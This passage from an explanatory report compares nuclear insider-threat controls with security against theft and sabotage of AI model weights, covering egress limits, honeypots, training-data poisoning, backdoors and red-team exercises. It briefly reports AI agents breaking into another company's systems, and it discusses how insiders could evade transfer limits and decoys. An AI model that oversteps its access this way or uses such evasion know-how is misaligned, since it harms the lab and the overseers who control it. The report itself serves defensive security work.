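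Preventive measures are harder to quantify, since nobody can count the thefts they prevented. The IAEA suggests testing whether procedures are adequate and whether employees follow them. For example, an operator can have a tester ask a colleague for their badge, or check whether people who changed jobs last month still have their old permissions.

Collusion creates too many scenarios to examine one by one. A site with 200 insiders has 19,900 possible pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. Sorting people into 12 job types reduces the pairs to 78 combinations, but ten targets would still produce 780 scenarios, each with several possible methods. An operator can realistically examine only the few most dangerous scenarios.

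In a related evaluation, RAND (2024) listed the routes an attacker could use to steal model weights and estimated how feasible each would be for five categories of attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts, only two of whom specialised in insider threats. Each score was a rounded average of expert opinions, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The scores therefore summarise informed judgment and don't measure how often a real defence would work.

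RAND also warned that strong defences on one route don't make up for weak defences on another. If a laboratory guards its main copy of the weights perfectly but leaves a second copy on a poorly protected server, a thief can take the second copy. An evaluation should therefore report the scenario in which theft was easiest, as well as an average.

### Why a stock check misses a copied file

Material accounting can't reveal that a file was copied, because the original stays where it was. Evidence that model weights were stolen is in the logs of who read the file and where the data went, so those logs are more important than their equivalents at a nuclear plant.

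A list of authorized copies is still useful because it lets the laboratory search for copies that shouldn't exist, such as one left over from an old experiment, and delete them before someone steals them.

Late detection is also much less useful when the stolen item is a copied file. The FBI recovered David Dale's two cans of uranium, but a laboratory can't be sure of recovering every copy of a file. The laboratory can still identify the thief, close their account and go to court, but it has to stop the transfer to keep the model secret.

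Delaying an insider would normally give defenders time to stop a theft. The IAEA recommends that nuclear sites keep material locked up and take out only the minimum that the work requires. It warns, however, that on a computer system delay may fail against an insider with valid credentials.

### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on how fast data can leave is a form of delay that works even on someone with a valid password. Like the detectors at a nuclear facility's exit, it applies to everything that leaves, no matter who takes it out. RAND notes that the weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. The table shows how long an example transfer of 1 terabyte would take at three speeds.

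| What leaves | Size | 1 megabit per second | 100 megabits per second | 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 22 hours | 13 minutes |
| Source code | 50 megabytes | Under 7 minutes | 4 seconds | Under a second |
| Notes on a training method | 20 kilobytes | Under a second | Under a second | Under a second |

Each figure is the size in bits divided by the speed. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so transferring it at a million bits per second takes 8 million seconds. A compressed copy would take less time.

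The limit on transfer speed has to suit how quickly the security team can respond. If the team needs a day to notice and stop a transfer, an insider could take about 1 percent of the weights at 1 megabit per second, or all of them at 100 megabits per second. No realistic limit gives the team enough time to protect the code, and a thief interrupted halfway through still has half of the files, all readable. RAND observes that a model's basic design is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take out without using the network.

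Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published in May 2025, describes preliminary limits of this kind around the systems that hold its weights. The company expected eventually to set them low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights undetected. In a longer report on the same safeguards, Anthropic said that introducing the limits had forced it to learn how data flowed out of its systems, which also made it better at detecting and responding to attacks.

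According to OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, the company's research network blocks outgoing connections unless OpenAI has specifically approved them. That would stop a transfer to a thief's private server but not necessarily a large transfer to an approved destination. A limit on transfer speed would hinder the large transfer but allow small ones to any destination, so a laboratory should use both controls. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had also cut parts of its infrastructure off from outside networks. In August 2026, after its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said it was restricting internet access further and tightening control over its weights.

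These are the companies' own accounts or press reports, and outsiders can't check them. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, an online critique, disputes that the company meets the security standard it set for itself.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how useful the limits are. Some considered them extremely useful for preventing theft, with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt that work. One difficulty is that a laboratory that sells access to its models has to send out answers all day. If 10,000 customers each receive 200 bytes of text per second, the laboratory sends out 16 megabits per second. At that rate, 1 terabyte would leave in under six days. The limits are more promising if the answers travel through a separate text-only channel and the systems that hold the weights have almost no other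 connection to the outside.

A thief could also stay well below the limit, much as Smirnov stayed below the permitted loss. At 0.1 megabits per second, copying 1 terabyte would take two and a half years. By then the model would probably be out of date, whereas plutonium stolen over the same period would still be usable in a weapon. The laboratory can make slow theft harder by limiting the total amount of data sent to each destination. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a month, copying 1 terabyte would take more than eight years, unless the thief could spread it across many destinations.

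Anyone who can change the limit can defeat it, just as an employee who can alter the alarm level on an exit detector can defeat the detector. The network engineers who control the limit should therefore be among the most closely vetted staff, and a second person should approve any increase.

The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying data out on a storage drive. The IAEA advises operators to consider blocking removable media on sensitive systems, and RAND's fourth security level includes a ban on unauthorized devices. An AI laboratory could search people leaving its server halls, where few staff work. Searching every programmer at the office door would achieve little, because many of them can read the code from home.

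The strictest option is to keep the weights on a network with no connection to the outside. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic was skeptical in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had given less attention to the physical security such a network would need.

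### Decoy files

The IAEA suggests that operators create false targets and watch who tries to reach them. A laboratory might put a file with a tempting name on a restricted server, fill it with meaningless data and set an alarm to go off if anyone opens it. Anthropic reported using similar decoys, which security engineers call honeypots.

A good decoy produces few false alarms, because nobody needs it for their work. Suppose a server holds 10,000 files, 50 of which are decoys. A thief who opened 100 files at random would have a 39 percent chance of triggering at least one decoy, but one who knew which file to take would avoid them. Decoys would probably not have caught Linwei Ding if he copied only documents that his job at Google allowed him to read.

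AI agents cause a new problem because an agent that searches a whole server on an engineer's behalf will open the decoys too. The alarm therefore has to distinguish a person from an agent, and investigators should read the agent's instructions before accusing anyone. An insider could also exploit the list of decoys, so very few people should have it.

### Sabotage of code, data and weights

A saboteur doesn't need to take anything out of the building, so exit searches and limits on outgoing data may not stop one. The IAEA recommends protecting a nuclear plant's essential equipment with backups and automatic shutdowns, so that an insider has to defeat several systems in different places. It advises storing spare parts away from the equipment they would replace, since otherwise one person could destroy both. Files used to restore a computer system should likewise be kept in a separate area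 with its own access control.

An AI laboratory can easily adopt these rules. It would keep clean copies of its code, training data and weights in storage that the people who work on the originals can't alter. It would also test whether it can restore the originals from these copies, because untested backups may not work.

A stock check is much better at finding a changed file than a copied one. Software can calculate a short fingerprint, called a cryptographic hash, from a file's contents. If anyone changes even one number in the weights, the fingerprint will almost certainly change. Anthropic requires programmers to cryptographically sign changes to its most sensitive code, which helps investigators establish whose key approved each change.

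Checking the stored file doesn't prove that customers are getting answers from it, since a saboteur could load a different model onto the servers. Anthropic (2026) reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing the text that passes between its internal systems, which revealed one rare, harmless fault. This is limited evidence that the method can detect a discrepancy.

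Neither check helps if the sabotage happened before the laboratory recorded the approved version. If someone plants harmful examples in the training data, the resulting model will match its recorded fingerprint but behave incorrectly. The laboratory can record where each batch of data came from and who changed it, then compare the model with one trained without a suspect batch. Retraining a large model would be expensive, so the laboratory might have to run the comparison on a smaller one, which may not react to the data in the same way.

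Anthropic hopes to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027. It plans to use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage by human insiders or AI systems. The IAEA's advice to examine weak signals together supports this plan. However, the records would also be a valuable target and would need protection from the people who administer them. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counted both theft of a model's weights and malicious changes to them as critical safety incidents.

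### Exercises inside a laboratory

Many of these controls can be tested. A red team, a group that plays the attacker with the company's permission, could start from an ordinary employee's account. RAND's fourth security level calls for manual and automated attempts to steal weights, and for occasional tests of employees' integrity. Anthropic used red-team exercises to look for gaps in its controls in 2025, but its standard at the time excluded the insiders closest to the weights. According to the commentator Zvi's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 policy requires protection against insiders and recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

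A laboratory could start with four pairs of insiders and targets.

| Insider | Target | Harmless test | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server administrator | Weights | Copy a dummy file of the same size to a company account outside the network | Data sent before the first alarm, and time until someone stops the transfer |
| Programmer | Source code | Download a large marked set of files unrelated to the tester's project | Whether anyone asks for a reason |
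| Data engineer | Training data | Add marked, harmless examples to a test copy | Whether the checks find them before training |
| Researcher | Algorithmic secrets | Ask another team for details the tester doesn't need | Whether the team refuses and reports the request |

Only a few senior people should know about a test beforehand, since Y-12's managers showed that an announced test is worth little. But the testers need written authority, and someone has to be able to call off the response before it harms anybody. For integrity tests, the company would do better to measure whether staff report a suspicious offer than to tempt them into accepting one, because employees who feel their employer is trying to trap them may stop reporting anything.

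The fourth test reveals something about the company's culture, but no test can reproduce a researcher describing a method to a friend over dinner. A laboratory that published only its success in protecting weights would give a misleading picture of its security.

Automation could let laboratories repeat some exercises often. Anthropic built an automated red team to attack the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and compared it with outside participants who could win rewards for finding weaknesses. Across eight questions tested against each of three generations of filters, the automated system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human effort took weeks to months.

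The company designed and judged this comparison itself, and the test concerned misuse by customers, so it is not evidence of whether an insider could steal weights. But a laboratory could run automated attempts to move a dummy file every week and after every change to the network. The IAEA advises operators to repeat their evaluations periodically and whenever the threat, the facility or its operations change. At an AI laboratory, the facility and its operations may change several times a month.

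## What the programs need from the state and the employer

A red team can test whether a company's alarms work, but someone also has to decide how good the alarms must be and what happens if they fail. At a nuclear plant, much of that is the State's job. The IAEA guide assumes a government that studies threats, a regulator that can refuse a licence, and a workforce that believes insiders are a real danger. An AI laboratory has to find substitutes for any of these it lacks.

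### What the guide takes for granted

The IAEA recommends that State authorities use credible information to write a national threat assessment or, where appropriate, a design basis threat, which describes the adversaries a site's defences must be able to stop. Either document should cover any credible insiders, including their attributes and motives. The operator then considers local conditions, such as crime levels or hostile groups near the site. The operator therefore doesn't have to guess whether a foreign intelligence service is recruiting engineers, which a government is better placed to know.

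The State also decides which jobs need a trustworthiness assessment, and its regulator usually sets the standard that the measures in an operator's security plan must meet. That standard depends on how serious the consequences of a malicious act would be and how likely an insider is to succeed.

Regulators should also collect information about malicious acts by insiders and the measures used against them, to look for trends and weaknesses. The IAEA suggests requiring operators to report attempted as well as completed acts, so that other operators can learn from them. The NRC did something similar after the 1979 Wilmington extortion by describing the case in a circular. Without a duty to report, a company that catches an insider has a reason to keep quiet, and its competitors may go on making the same mistake.

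All of this depends on security culture, the shared attitudes and habits that affect how people treat security. The IAEA holds that this culture rests on recognizing that a credible threat exists and that security is important. A regulator can't make staff believe this, but it can order a plant to train them and can check what they do, for example by sending a tester without a badge to see who holds a door open.

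### How States check and share practice

The IAEA can't compel an operator to fix a weakness, as national inspectors usually can, and it sends experts only when a State invites them. Its main service for these visits began in 1996 and had reviewed security in 60 countries by its 100th mission, according to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*.

Nuclear Engineering International reported on one such mission to Bangladesh. A British inspector led an eight-person team that included experts from Russia and the United States. Over 12 days they reviewed the country's nuclear security, including information and computer security, and visited a power plant under construction. Foreign experts may notice bad habits that local inspectors have come to accept. But a State with poor security can choose not to invite them, and confidentiality rules limit what the public learns.

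The missions have also become less frequent. Holgate (2025), in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, counted three in 2024, down from five or six a year before the pandemic. The IAEA completed five in the year to June 2025, but the two periods overlap, so this may not be a recovery. Holgate, a former US ambassador to the IAEA, says nuclear security is in "a phase of regression", with less money and less attention from governments. She also points out that the main treaties have no means of enforcement.

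She makes an exception for INFCIRC/908, a joint statement on insider threats. The United States sponsored it in 2016, and 27 States and INTERPOL supported it at the start, according to the IAEA's *Communication Dated 22 December 2016 Received From the Permanent Mission*. The IAEA's *Joint Statement on Mitigating Insider Threats* (2024) lists 35 States. The total may be 36, because the list omits Poland, which had sent a note about the statement that summer (IAEA, *Communication dated 4 July 2024 received from the Permanent Mission*, 2024). Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, are not on the list.

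The statement's members promise to reduce insider risks through actions that "may include one or more" items from a long list, which ranges from a national policy to two-person rules and drug tests. A State could therefore keep its promise with a training course alone. One item that AI companies could copy is a process for employees to report, without being blamed, any condition that might affect their security duties.

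Members have also set up a working group, which produces practical tools and holds a workshop every two years and a symposium every three. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, co-hosted the 2024 symposium in Brussels. More than 200 people from 65 countries attended, so at least 29 of those countries had not joined the statement. *Advancing INFCIRC/908 Insider Threat Mitigation International Working Group* (Noonan, Landers and colleagues, 2026) sets out the group's plans for 2025 to 2027. The IAEA also scheduled a five-day course in Austria for August 2026, in which participants would design insider scenarios for an imaginary facility and test measures against them.

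This activity spreads knowledge, but it doesn't show whether sites have become harder to steal from. Holgate cites a 2023 index in which only 24 of 47 countries with significant nuclear facilities had publicly reported on their security progress in the previous two years.

### Fewer inspections at American reactors

The United States has a stronger check than any invited mission, because the NRC inspects reactors itself and can suspend or revoke a licence. In February 2026 it published a staff proposal to roughly halve the hours that inspectors spend directly on security. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) lists eight of the eleven baseline inspection procedures that the staff wanted to retire, including those on access authorization, access control, security training and fitness for duty. Two broader procedures, "Security Operations" and "Security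 Performance", would take over the parts that matter most for risk.

The commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved the proposal in early April (*Staff Requirements*, 2026). The NRC scheduled a public meeting for 9 June to discuss the changes, including the new Security Operations procedure. The decision changes how the NRC inspects plants, but the rules on vetting and drug testing stay in force unless a separate June 2026 proposal relaxes them.

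The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* justifies the change on the grounds that inspectors should assess a plant's overall security rather than go through a list of separate requirements. That could help against insiders, because an inspector who follows one employee's file through vetting, drug tests and badge records may notice a gap that three specialists would each miss. But in half the time, inspectors will probably look at fewer files, and they will find a missing background check only if they open that employee's file.

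The staff also proposed inspecting material accounting "as-needed", based on a plant's performance, instead of every three years. This would be a bad rule for a site like Luch, whose poor records made it look as though nothing was wrong. It is less worrying at a power reactor, where most of the nuclear material is in large fuel assemblies that plant workers can count.

The American Nuclear Society reported that the NRC will also stop leading mock attacks by 2028 and will instead observe while plant operators run them. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, Edwin Lyman called the result "a stage-managed event". His worry is reasonable, because managers at Y-12 told guards the targets of mock attacks in advance. AI companies that want to copy American nuclear oversight should therefore decide which version to copy,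 the 2025 program or its lighter replacement.

### Which of these conditions AI laboratories meet

No American law requires a laboratory to defend itself against a threat the government has defined. Some companies probably receive warnings from the FBI or intelligence agencies, but they choose which attackers to plan for. Even under the EU's Code of Practice, the company writes its own security goal. IFP wants US intelligence agencies to issue regular and emergency reports on threats to AI systems, and to speed up security clearances so that key employees can read them.

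Duties to report insider incidents are narrow. The EU Code asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days. The California law that protects some whistleblowers also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state, but they must report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. Neither duty clearly covers the documents Ding took from Google or the conversations allegedly recorded at OpenAI.

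Companies that do classified work for the US government have stricter duties. They must run an insider threat program, appoint a senior official to lead it, and report suspicious contacts and worrying information about employees who hold clearances. These rules are the closest American equivalent to the nuclear system, and they already apply to any laboratory with a classified contract. But they protect classified information, so they may not cover an engineer who works only on a commercial model.

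The Associated Press reported that six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. The table compares these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Does it cover personnel security? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office, with outside security reviews in some cases | Yes, mainly for people who could reach unreleased weights |
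| California law | State officials, who can seek fines | Partly. Companies must describe how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside, but the law doesn't prescribe vetting |
| Rules for classified contracts | A federal security agency | Yes, for classified work |
| White House accord | An external auditor | Unclear. "Internal controls" could include vetting or only tests of models |

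An audit helps against insiders only if the auditor's instructions cover them. This applies to the accord and to audits under a state measure such as Illinois's SB 315. An auditor who tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests learns nothing about who can copy it. To check an insider program, the auditor would need to see the list of people with access to the weights, a sample of vetting files, the requests that colleagues refused to approve, and the results of exercises. This access would make the auditor an insider who knows the company's weaknesses and also needs vetting.

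Nobody can close an AI laboratory the way the NRC can close a reactor, because a company needs no licence to train a model or use it internally. If a developer breaks the AI Act, the European Commission can restrict its model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market, and the US government can take away a company's right to do classified work. Either would cost the company money, but neither would stop work on an unreleased model, which may be what an insider most wants to steal.

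The evidence on security culture is mixed. NDTV reported that some OpenAI employees raised security concerns with the company's leaders and board, and concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. In 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Three people also said that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, which employees often modified. OpenAI says it now reviews them regularly. If these accounts are accurate, some staff already believed in the threat and their managers were harder to convince. Security training for ordinary employees wouldn't solve that problem, but a regulator or an independent board member might.

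### The argument for copying the nuclear model

People who want AI companies to adopt nuclear rules rely on an analogy with four premises.

1. Theft or sabotage at a leading laboratory could cause harm comparable to theft or sabotage at a nuclear site.
2. The nuclear measures reduce the risk.
3. Laboratories are similar enough to nuclear sites for the measures to work there.
4. The cost is tolerable.

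One objection to comparing the harms is that the effects of a nuclear bomb are known, while forecasts of disaster from a stolen model depend on abilities the model may not have and on what the thief does with it. Some of the evidence also concerns economic value rather than harm. IFP cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI will raise global GDP by 7 percent, which explains why a rival would want the technology but doesn't show that a theft would kill anyone.

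Supporters can reply that the graded approach doesn't require every model to be dangerous. Companies already plan special safeguards for models that could help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, and a thief could run such a model without those safeguards. IFP adds the example of a foreign power that plants a back door in an AI system and waits for a war to use it. The comparison is therefore plausible for a few of the most capable models, but much weaker for most of a laboratory's other files.

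Nuclear thefts may be rare because few people want uranium and fewer know how to sell it, rather than because the measures work. Smirnov stole 1.5 kg without having a buyer. The number of States in INFCIRC/908 and the number of IAEA missions measure effort rather than results. But a laboratory can test many of the measures itself. For example, it can move a dummy file and time the response, which is cheaper and safer than a test with real uranium. No such test exists for vetting and morale, so a company that adopts those measures is relying on the judgment of nuclear practitioners.

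The premise that conditions are similar is the weakest of the four. American reactor operators can search FBI records, tell each other whom they have refused access, and lose their licence, but little of this applies to AI companies. Supporters answer that governments created those conditions and could do so again. The NRC's access rule dates only from 1991, more than thirty years after the first American power reactors opened, and IFP cites the NRC as a precedent for changing employment law to allow stricter screening of AI staff. This is a good answer where the missing condition is a law, but no law can make a training method as hard to carry out of the building as a fuel assembly.

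Cost is the objection companies feel most directly. A reactor makes the same product every year, so a slow approval rarely loses it customers. A laboratory that releases a model three months late may lose its lead, perhaps to a foreign company with no such rules. However, a theft can also destroy that lead. The burden of a rule also depends heavily on how many people it covers. Two-person approval for a hundred engineers is a nuisance, while clearances for several thousand employees could stop a company from hiring.

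IFP suggests developing the strictest protections now and using them only if AI becomes important enough to national security. It argues that having this option would not by itself slow AI progress. That may be true of government research on secure hardware, but preparation inside a company takes engineers away from other work, as OpenAI found when it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security.

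### A government program or voluntary ones

IFP proposes a national program over two to three years, led from the White House. The US cybersecurity agency CISA would work with the agency that handles government background checks to develop screening for AI staff. Intelligence and military agencies would attack important AI systems in quarterly exercises, sometimes with an insider's credentials. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. The government would also build a highly secure data center at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Companies might use the new tools voluntarily, or the government might pay or require them to.

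The economic case for this program is that a company bears only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and that better security would lower the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. The improvement is worth $10 million a year to the company and $100 million to society as a whole. If it costs $50 million a year, the company will reject it, even though society would gain. IFP also argues that a company that spends heavily on security alone falls behind its rivals. A common rule would remove that disadvantage against American rivals but not foreign ones.

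There is also a serious case for leaving the programs to the companies. They know their own systems and can change a rule in a week, whereas the NRC took more than a year to turn a presidential order into a proposal. A government that screens AI staff might exclude foreign researchers for political reasons, or use what it learns to put pressure on a company it dislikes. Officials who test every laboratory would also know the whole industry's weaknesses, and a single leaker like Edward Snowden could reveal them.

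Voluntary programs have the opposite weakness, since a company can relax its rules when money is short and nobody outside will know. The nuclear industry found a middle course after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends industry experts to review its members' plants. Operators have strong reasons to listen, partly because the NRC may act if they don't. AI companies could start similar reviews of their insider programs without waiting for a law, but currently no regulator has the same power to act if they ignore the findings.

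Governments could apply some of that pressure without licensing laboratories. They could require companies to report any confirmed insider theft of weights, code or algorithmic secrets, even if nobody has been hurt. In return, governments could give the companies regular threat briefings. They could also make an audit of personnel security a condition of government contracts. These steps would leave each company free to choose its own security measures, and the reports would begin to provide the evidence on insider incidents that both industries lack.
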